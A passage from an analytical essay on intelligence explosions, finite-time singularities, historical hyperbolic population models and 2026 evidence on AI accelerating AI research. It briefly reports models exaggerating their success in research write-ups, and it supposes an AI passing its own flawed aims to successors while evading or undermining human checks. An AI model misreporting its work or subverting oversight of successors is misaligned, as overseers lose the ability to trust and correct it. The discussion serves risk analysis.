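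Software may have much more room to improve. Forethought compares the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, with an assumed future training run of 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, matching the brain would make training 100,000 times as efficient. Forethought adds a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because people spend little of their childhood on focused study and evolution did not design the brain for this purpose. The middle of the resulting range is a 10¹²-fold gain in efficiency. Forethought stresses that this is a rough guess, because nobody knows how useful an operation in a brain is compared with one in a chip.

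More chips would also help. Forethought estimates that the energy supply for chips could grow by a factor of 10⁵ on Earth, or 10¹⁴ if machines captured all of the Sun's output. Combined with gains from software and from chips near Landauer's limit, the total factor would be 10²³ on Earth or 10³² with all of the Sun's output.

Ord lists limits that self-improvement could reach sooner. Even the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program. Training data contain little about skills that people can't put into words. The first self-improving systems may have flaws that stop self-improvement early. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game that starts from a hopeless position or fail to predict chaotic events.

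### From a hyperbola to an S-curve

Growth towards a ceiling produces an S-curve. Benford's resistive term, which stops hyperbolic growth at a ceiling K, gives a simple example:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K).

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 1/4 and the ceiling is 200. Without the ceiling, A would reach 4 at year three and become infinite at year four. With it, A is 3.9 at year three, 100 shortly after year four and 198 about six weeks later. The two curves differ by less than 3% at year three, about a year before one becomes infinite and the other levels off. The leveling off is also hard to foresee, because growth keeps speeding up until A reaches two-thirds of its ceiling.

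A new technology can raise such a ceiling and start another S-curve, but only up to the physical limits.

### How much room is left

These limits still allow an enormous change. Hutter accepts them, but replies that turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would still be "a reasonable approximation to a true singularity". The numbers largely support this. Gaining only six of Forethought's 12 factors of ten would make software a million times as efficient as it is today, and the difference between that and infinity might hardly matter to someone living through the change.

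The reply works less well for chips of the present type. A 200-fold gain is large, but it is far smaller than the gain between 1946 and 2000, when the energy efficiency of computers doubled about 36 times, which multiplied it by tens of billions. Going far beyond 200-fold depends on technologies that nobody has yet built at scale. Even if the physical limit is distant, progress could become very slow long before reaching it if each improvement takes much more research than the last.

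A millionfold gain in efficiency also does not necessarily mean a comparable gain in intelligence. Nobody knows where humans fall on Hutter's intelligence scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Machines could become incomprehensibly more intelligent than people before reaching the maximum if humans are near the bottom, but if humans are already near the top, people could still understand even machines with vast computing power, though the machines would be cleverer. Hutter doubts that humans are so close to the maximum but cannot rule it out.

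## World population and output as earlier curves to infinity

Human population grew hyperbolically for many centuries but no longer does. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They calculated that the population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. When the date came, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

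### The doomsday equation

Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and so act together against nature, in which case a larger population might grow faster. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with a power of the population N, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958:

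N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The curve corresponds to an exponent r of 2.01 in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, almost the same as in the halving series.

The fraction .87 puts the date in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, adds in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never expected the catastrophe. He wanted people to regulate their own numbers, with what the paper calls a "peoplo-stat", before the planet's limits did.

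The table compares the equation with the record.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Record (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 |

For three decades the doomsday equation's population predictions were too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the prediction at the halfway point in 1994. The curves of actual and predicted population crossed at about that time.

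The growth rate had fallen below the equation's much earlier. In the 1960s the equation required growth of 1.6% a year, and population grew by 2.0%. In the 1970s actual growth was just under the required 1.9%, and in the 1980s it was 1.8% against a required 2.4%. But by 1970 population was about 13% above the equation's curve, so it did not fall back to the curve until the mid-1990s, some twenty years after growth first fell short.

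The equation could not have held to the end, because at the start of 2026 it required population to double in just over five months, less than the length of a pregnancy.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic explanation for their curve. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas for everyone. In the simplest version, technology A improves at the percentage rate

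(dA/dt)/A = gN,

where g is research productivity per person.

The other half of the loop comes from Malthus. More people on the same land means less for each of them. Kremer's equation for income per person amounts to

y = A/N^s,

where s is the share of output that goes to land. For most of history, population rose whenever income was above some customary level and fell whenever it was below. If income therefore stays near that level, N has to grow 1/s times as fast as A. Combining the two halves gives

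dN/dt = (g/s)N²,

which is hyperbolic growth.

With Kremer's generous figure of one third for s, each doubling of technology supports eight times as many people, which makes the loop hard to stop. If ideas get harder to find at the rate β, the exponent falls from 2 to 2 − sβ, which stays above 1 for any β below 3, compared with a limit on β of 1 for artificial researchers on fixed hardware.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Over 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the level of population accounted for 92% of the variation in the growth rate. That figure overstates the model's fit, because most of the variation comes from the twentieth century. It fell to 62% when Kremer gave long periods more weight. But the acceleration started long before modern industry, with population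 growth rising from about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to about 0.07% a year from then until 1600.

Kremer's other test compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans arrived, and they did. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and then Tasmania, where people lacked even the boomerang. Flinders Island came last, its inhabitants having died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

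Five regions is a small sample, and large landmasses differ from small ones in other ways, such as the variety of plants and animals that people can domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the regions better than their actual population densities. When Kremer set its constants to match the Old World in 1500, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with 0.36 in his own source.

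### How birth rates broke the loop

In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to higher income. As technological progress speeds up, births can no longer keep pace, and people get richer. Extra income leads to more surviving children when people are poor but fewer when they are rich, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and education takes longer. Population growth then slows even though technology is still improving. Kremer notes that without this slowdown, his equation would also give an infinite population in finite time.

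The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the doomsday equation's failure to its neglect of finite resources. Kremer's explanation fits the timing better, because growth slowed while incomes were rising, and birth rates fell first in rich countries. Cohen likewise told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Nater (2026) reports in *Experts*, an article for the advocacy group Population Connection, that by March 2026 two-thirds of the world's population lived in countries with fewer than 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population steady.

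The feedback loop between population and technology stopped because better technology no longer led to more people. Larger populations still produce more ideas.

### The receding date

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, repeated the curve fitting with United Nations population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output since the year 0, and share prices, including an American index extended back to 1790. With forty more years of data, the simplest curve reached infinite population in 2078, more than fifty years later than the earlier estimate.

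They then added oscillations that get shorter as the critical date approaches, as happens in some models of materials about to break. With these, the best estimate from the population data moved to 2056. Repeating the fit with a few points added or removed gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, and the share index gave 2053. But the oscillations add adjustable constants, which always allow a closer fit, and a second solution for the same population data gave 2079.

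Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, but argued that friction and the finite size of a system always round off real singularities. They added that the slowdown came 80 years before their critical date, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. They still expected an abrupt change of regime, but without anything becoming infinite. This view is hard to test because acceleration and deceleration both count as support for it. Their share price forecast, which was easier to check, had the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600, having grown by roughly 5% a year since the start of 2000.

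In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman modeled world output as growing faster as it gets larger, with random shocks that can speed up or slow growth for long periods. Fitted to twelve thousand years of world output, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite. A commenter in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that slow periods tend to persist, which Roodman had left out for simplicity. The commenter argued that the slow growth of recent decades should therefore delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years.

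### Guesses about the ancient world

The fits to output are less independent of the fits to population than they look. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating World GDP*, took population from Kremer and had to reconstruct income before 1820. One of DeLong's two methods assumed a constant relationship between population growth and income per person. Johansen and Sornette used DeLong's series, so part of the agreement they found between the dates for output and population came from how the data were constructed. The main alternative series, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, has a similar problem. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones for his population estimates before 1500. Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the same atlas.

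Kremer defends the ancient population figures by arguing that growth was so slow that even a large percentage error in the growth rate is tiny in absolute terms. Random errors would also tend to hide his result, because underestimating the population in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results. These are good arguments that growth sped up over the millennia, but they give much weaker support for the exact shape of the curve, which determines the date at which it reaches infinity.

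Hanson, who questioned Vinge in 1998, proposed in 2000 that world output has grown through a sequence of exponential eras rather than along a single curve to infinity. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial economy. The growth rate is steady within each era and jumps between eras. Another jump as large as the last, a factor of 60, would cut the doubling time to three months.

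Kremer's data are not enough to tell whether growth followed a smooth curve or jumped. He found no clear break at the industrial revolution when he used all his data, but found one when he stopped at 1960. Hanson's eras do not rule out infinity either. If each era multiplied output by the same factor of a few hundred, and growth was at least 60 times as fast as in the era before, infinitely many eras would fit into a few centuries, just as infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But three eras provide only two jumps, which are too few to date the next one.

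### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the modern economy, in a paper that circulated from 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. In his model, labour is fixed while computers and software, which he calls information capital, become 10% more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, which makes them substitutes. Machines gradually take over production, and since they also produce more machines, growth accelerates. As Hanson observed in *Failed Singularity Model*, this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. After about 70 years, growth becomes extremely fast.

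Nordhaus calls this a singularity, but output in the model is finite at every date. Its growth rate eventually rises exponentially, which makes output a double exponential. For practical purposes, he set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20% a year. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a true infinity from a related model, in which machines become more productive through data the economy produces, rather than at a fixed rate set from outside.

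Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity and checked them mostly against American data up to about 2015.

| Sign | Finding |
|---|---|
| Machines readily replace workers (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: the estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes: by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
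| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio fell, then levelled off |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it would take more than 100 years to dominate |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use computers, revealing gains that the statistics miss elsewhere | No |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. But growth in the simulation looks ordinary for decades before it accelerates, so the tests are weak evidence against a later acceleration. The projection also assumes that the share's rise will not speed up, which is the point in question.

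The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has turned Nordhaus's list of indicators into a regular monitor, with fixed rules for how strongly each one points to a takeoff. The lab cautions that even if every indicator were positive, this would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

Productivity is the sign currently in dispute. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had started to benefit from earlier investment in AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that output has grown at about its 2013 to 2019 pace, while labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. Companies may simply be shedding hours they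 no longer need after a disruption. Investment in new technology should also have made capital grow faster, but capital growth fell.

Capital's share of income might give a clearer signal. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), labour's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Capital's share would then rise more in two months than it did in a year when Nordhaus measured it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to explode but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

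### Machines in place of children

Population is a strong example for the view that such curves always bend. The equation closely fit two thousand years of data and kept working for three decades after publication. It left out the cause of the bend, which closer study of the 24 data points would not have revealed. In Rocha's reading, von Foerster's larger point was that people adapt, so past data alone will not predict what they do. A curve for machine progress could likewise bend for a reason that nobody has yet modeled.

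Proponents of the opposing view accept all this but focus on why the curve bent. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the long acceleration to labour, capital and technology all increasing as output rose. Once richer people had fewer children, labour stopped increasing with output, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. If machines can do the work of people, including research, higher output can again increase the number of workers, because factories can build them. Wealth also gives people less reason to stop building machines than to stop having children, because a productive machine earns its owner money, while parents bear most of the cost of a child.

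I find the second argument convincing as an explanation of why the earlier growth pattern broke down, but it works only to the extent that machines replace people. If some necessary task still needs a person, the number of people limits growth as before. Owners can also spend their profits instead of building more machines, and governments can restrict what owners build.

Even if machines restored the feedback loop, the old dates would not apply. The curves that end in 2026, 2047 or 2052 describe a world in which technology fed people and people had ideas. A loop that runs through machines would have its own constants, which would depend on how quickly the machines improve, what they cost and how much of the research they can do. These can't be estimated from historical population figures.

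## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Estimating the constants of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires data on AI research itself, and AI companies hold most of that data. The best outside assessment of it so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers only Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concludes that AI is probably the main reason the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before.

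### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude.

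The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny adds that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimates "around twice", for well-specified tasks only, and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

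When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also points out that the data then no longer support the view, which one can argue from public models alone, that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace. An earlier analysis of the Mythos jump, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had suggested that the model might be larger than the trend predicted, so that later models would fall back to a slower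 pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers at the company described "signs of life" there.

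Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The missing parts include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This finding bears most directly on whether the loop can keep going, so the missing details on bottlenecks are a particular loss.

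Anthropic's own estimate was similar. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Both estimates rest on Anthropic's data, so their agreement supports the arithmetic but isn't independent confirmation of the speed-up.

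### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic has also published figures on the work that goes into building its models, which a benchmark index doesn't measure. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

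In March 2026 the company also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used in their threshold calculation. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

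There is good reason to distrust such surveys. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but nobody has a reliable updated measurement. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that METR's follow-up gave unreliable data, mainly because more and more programmers refused to join a study in which they would sometimes have to work without AI.

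Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out the productivity gain from the code itself. Suppose that research output depends on code C and on everything else N, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

Y = C^s × N^(1−s),

where s is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, N stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^s. With half the time spent on coding, that is √8, or about 2.8.

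The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but other values hardly change the answer. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is of limited use by itself, so researchers spend only 17% of their time on code and must write it 23 times as fast to produce 8 times as much. They spend the time they save on other work and produce 2.75 times as much research. If the elasticity is 2, they spend 83% of their time on code, need to write it only 4.8 times as fast, and produce 2.9 times as much research.

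An eightfold rise in code suggests that coding and the rest of research are not perfect complements the way left and right shoes are, provided the additional code is worth having. If they were, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could only double their other work even if code took no time, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

That proviso is the weak point, because AI may use more lines for the same job. Kwa makes a rough correction for this and gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that shows an experiment's progress, or writing more because it has become fun. The assumed share of working time, one half, is also a guess, and it affects the result much more than the elasticity does. A share of 30% gives a gain of 1.9, and a share of 70% gives 4.3. Kwa's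 central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

Research needs compute as well as people. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers' labour becomes 2.5 times as productive and compute stays the same, research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Their labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

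### Research without a fixed target

The gains are largest where someone has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. On average, the sped-up code ran about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

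Another experiment posed the problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

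Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement by collecting 129 moments at which a researcher was about to take a wrong turn and asking Claude what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's next move in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The test favours Claude, since every case began with a human mistake. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was good, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

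Two outside studies gave models less human guidance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the published method, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent one.

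*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. Two agents each received the central question of an unpublished paper, computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if for a conference. They gave one agent's paper 2 points out of 6 and the other's 1, according to R&D World, and complained of weak experiments and unsupported conclusions. One called the choices of method "bizarre". Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind, but the faults they listed concern judgement more than programming skill.

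These results are consistent with a doubled pace of research at Anthropic. People there choose the questions, and machines do a rapidly growing share of the work that follows. Step 2 of the singularity argument, in which machines take over the research, is therefore well advanced for running experiments but much less so for choosing them. Human attention then becomes the scarce input. Anthropic has already noticed this in software development, where Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it.

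### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) thinks poor judgement will not hold AI back for long. In 2024, the best models could barely solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions. By the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. AI made this progress with little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields, a weakness that Ord has pointed out.

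Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they often value a new concept more than another proof. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains better models, and doesn't need to know why. Many past advances also combined ideas that were already available. Patel reports the view of Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Persistence and wide reading, both of which machines have plenty of, might then be enough to make such advances. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

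The comparison leaves out how results are checked. A computer can verify a finished proof quickly and with certainty. To find out whether a training recipe works, a laboratory has to train a model, and a success on a small model may not carry over to a large one, as Anthropic's experiment on supervision showed. An AI that tries ten thousand recipes needs ten thousand training runs. Patel is probably right that machines can make a great deal of progress without deep theory, but AI's speed in mathematics is a poor guide to its speed in a field where each test takes time and computing power.

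### How strong a loop the figures imply

If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capability grows through more training compute and better software. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for software improving 2 to 3 times as fast.

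Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software, so software progress that is 2 to 3 times faster implies labour that is 4 to 9 times faster. Cotra raises the labour figure to about 10, because a year of faster progress has also used up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

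Under the same assumptions, Kwa's estimate that researchers get 2.5 times as much done implies that software improves about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The overall speedup is close to METR's figure for all developers and well below its main estimate. Kwa's data end in the spring and exclude any help with work other than coding, so both calculations may be right for their own dates. But the gap between 2.5 and 10 shows great uncertainty about how much more researchers get done with AI, which is what drives the loop.

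In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argued in September that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam combined a model of the feedback with evidence that progress was not speeding up and that keeping up the pace took exponentially more resources. The estimate corresponds to a reproduction number of 0.1 to 0.2, which would have to exceed 1 for improvements to grow from one generation to the next.

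A loop that weak would hardly be visible. With a reproduction number R, each outside improvement of 1% leads to a further R%, then R²%, and so on, totaling 1/(1 − R)%. Naam's values of 0.1 to 0.2 therefore speed up progress by 11% to 25%. If METR is right that the pace has risen by 90% and that AI accounts for four-fifths of this, AI has added 72%, so R is about 0.4, two to four times Naam's values. If we use the figure for all developers instead, AI has added 32% and R is 0.24, only slightly above Naam's range.

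METR's findings undermine one of Naam's premises, that there is no acceleration, but they do not refute his conclusion. A loop with a strength of 0.4 would still have to become 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures correspond to a strength of 0.6, with a gain of 9% per point where 15% is needed. However, the formula applies only once the faster pace is steady. If progress at Anthropic was still speeding up in October, the loop's true strength could be higher, possibly above 1.

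### What can follow a doubling

A doubled pace is good evidence that AI speeds up research, but it can be followed by very different futures. Suppose β is 1, roughly the estimate for software, and that research effort and software efficiency both tripled every year before AI helped. The table, which measures progress in years at the old pace, shows four ways to make two years of progress in one.

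| What AI does | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies research effort by 4, once | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Helps just enough to keep the pace doubled | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes the pace double every year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Makes growth hyperbolic | 2 | infinite after three months | no value |

In the first row, AI suddenly makes researchers four times as productive but then gives them no further boost. They quickly use up the easier ideas, the next ones take more work, and within two years the pace is almost back to normal. Software permanently remains about four times as efficient as it would have been without the boost.

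Sustaining the pace in the second row requires research effort to grow ninefold every year, because software now improves ninefold every year. Hiring and new chips supply a factor of three, so AI's contribution must triple every year to supply the rest. Cotra also argues, without these numbers, that AI must help more and more just to maintain the new pace. If Anthropic keeps its doubled pace through 2027 without faster growth in staff or compute, that would itself be a sign that the loop is strengthening.

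In the third row, growth is double exponential and stays finite at every date. Only the fourth row is a finite-time singularity. A year of data cannot distinguish it from the other rows, for the same reason that local growth rates could not do so earlier.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a precedent for a lasting speed-up without a runaway. Epoch AI compared them with ordinary language models and found that, on three of four measures, the best description was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. People caused this change by training models in a new way. Epoch AI notes that several other accelerating curves fit any single measure well, so it could not determine the growth rate precisely.

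The second year should be more informative than the first, if anyone can measure it. The title of METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities" as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score near the maximum. Scores on such a test level off even if the models improve faster and faster, so an acceleration that belongs in the third row could look like one from the first.

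## What depends on whether the acceleration is finite

Most of the dangers that people see in self-improving AI would exist even if progress never became infinite. A literal infinity matters mainly to claims that machines will overcome every obstacle by a definite date. For example, guessing a code of 512 random bits takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps even with the best possible quantum search. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which works at the physical limit, would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years, while an infinitely fast computer would finish at once. Infinite computing speed would therefore defeat every safeguard that relies on the difficulty of a calculation, but some of these safeguards can hold if speed stays finite. It then also makes sense to ask how much time a precaution gains.

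### A decade of progress every year

Ord gives a simple finite example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI capability would follow a curve A(t) with only human researchers, and self-improvement changes it to A(10t). An exponential curve would still be exponential, but its doubling time would be one tenth as long. Capability stays finite, but each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. Solomonoff imagined a century's inventions arriving in one year, which would be a hundredfold speed-up, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twofold.

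Such a speed-up is dangerous because other things, such as political institutions, keep their old pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares these institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Amodei notes that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. At ten times the pace, the same progress would take less than five months, and a government elected for four years would have to deal with forty years of progress.

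Slow change does not guarantee good decisions either. Solomonoff pointed out that people had many years to think about nuclear energy, and he thought they used it badly anyway.

### Four dangers of a finite speed-up

Ord worries that self-improvement would speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Safety research, debate inside the company and public understanding might all fall behind. AI could speed up safety research too. If safety and capability research both went ten times as fast, each gain in capability would come with as much safety research as before. But lawmaking would not speed up with them, and safety research may be harder to automate, because researchers can test whether a model writes better code but not whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has tried.

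In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less hopeful in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland doubts that, even with AI's help, people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (give it the aims they intend).

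A flawed system could also pass on its flaws. If it writes its successor's code, training data and tests, it could deliberately give the successor its own aims, and the successor could do the same. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile would then matter for every later machine. But the flaw would have to go undetected in every round. If people had a 30% chance of catching it each time, it would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten rounds. The system would also need to know how to instil particular aims in a successor, which its own developers evidently failed to do. These are good reasons to doubt that flaws would spread automatically, but the 3% is too low if the system helps to run the checks or if its successors get better at hiding the flaw.

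Larger jumps between systems would give people less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones. Suppose a company releases one major model a year. If progress became ten times faster and the company kept to that schedule, each release would contain a decade's progress at the old pace, and the public would never see the mistakes that the models in between would have made. In Ord's own analysis, though, the most explosive growth comes from shorter rounds, not larger gains, and the company could instead release ten models a year. People would then see every stage, but for about five weeks each, which is little time to notice a problem, find its cause and agree on a remedy.

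Finally, a small lead might become decisive. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every year, a company four months ahead of its rival has software that is 26% more efficient, and this advantage stays constant. If progress is ten times as fast, the same four-month lead makes its software ten times as efficient as the rival's. In the halving series, the gap also keeps widening. A day and a half before the end of the series, the leader's computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, while the rival's are only 8 times as fast.

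In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which can run more artificial researchers and more experiments. Parrack doubts that a lead of a few months matters most between countries. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, Chinese companies can also train their models on the output of American ones or steal algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. A lead is more likely to become decisive between companies that have similar computing power and keep their secrets well.

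### Clinical trials and other slow steps

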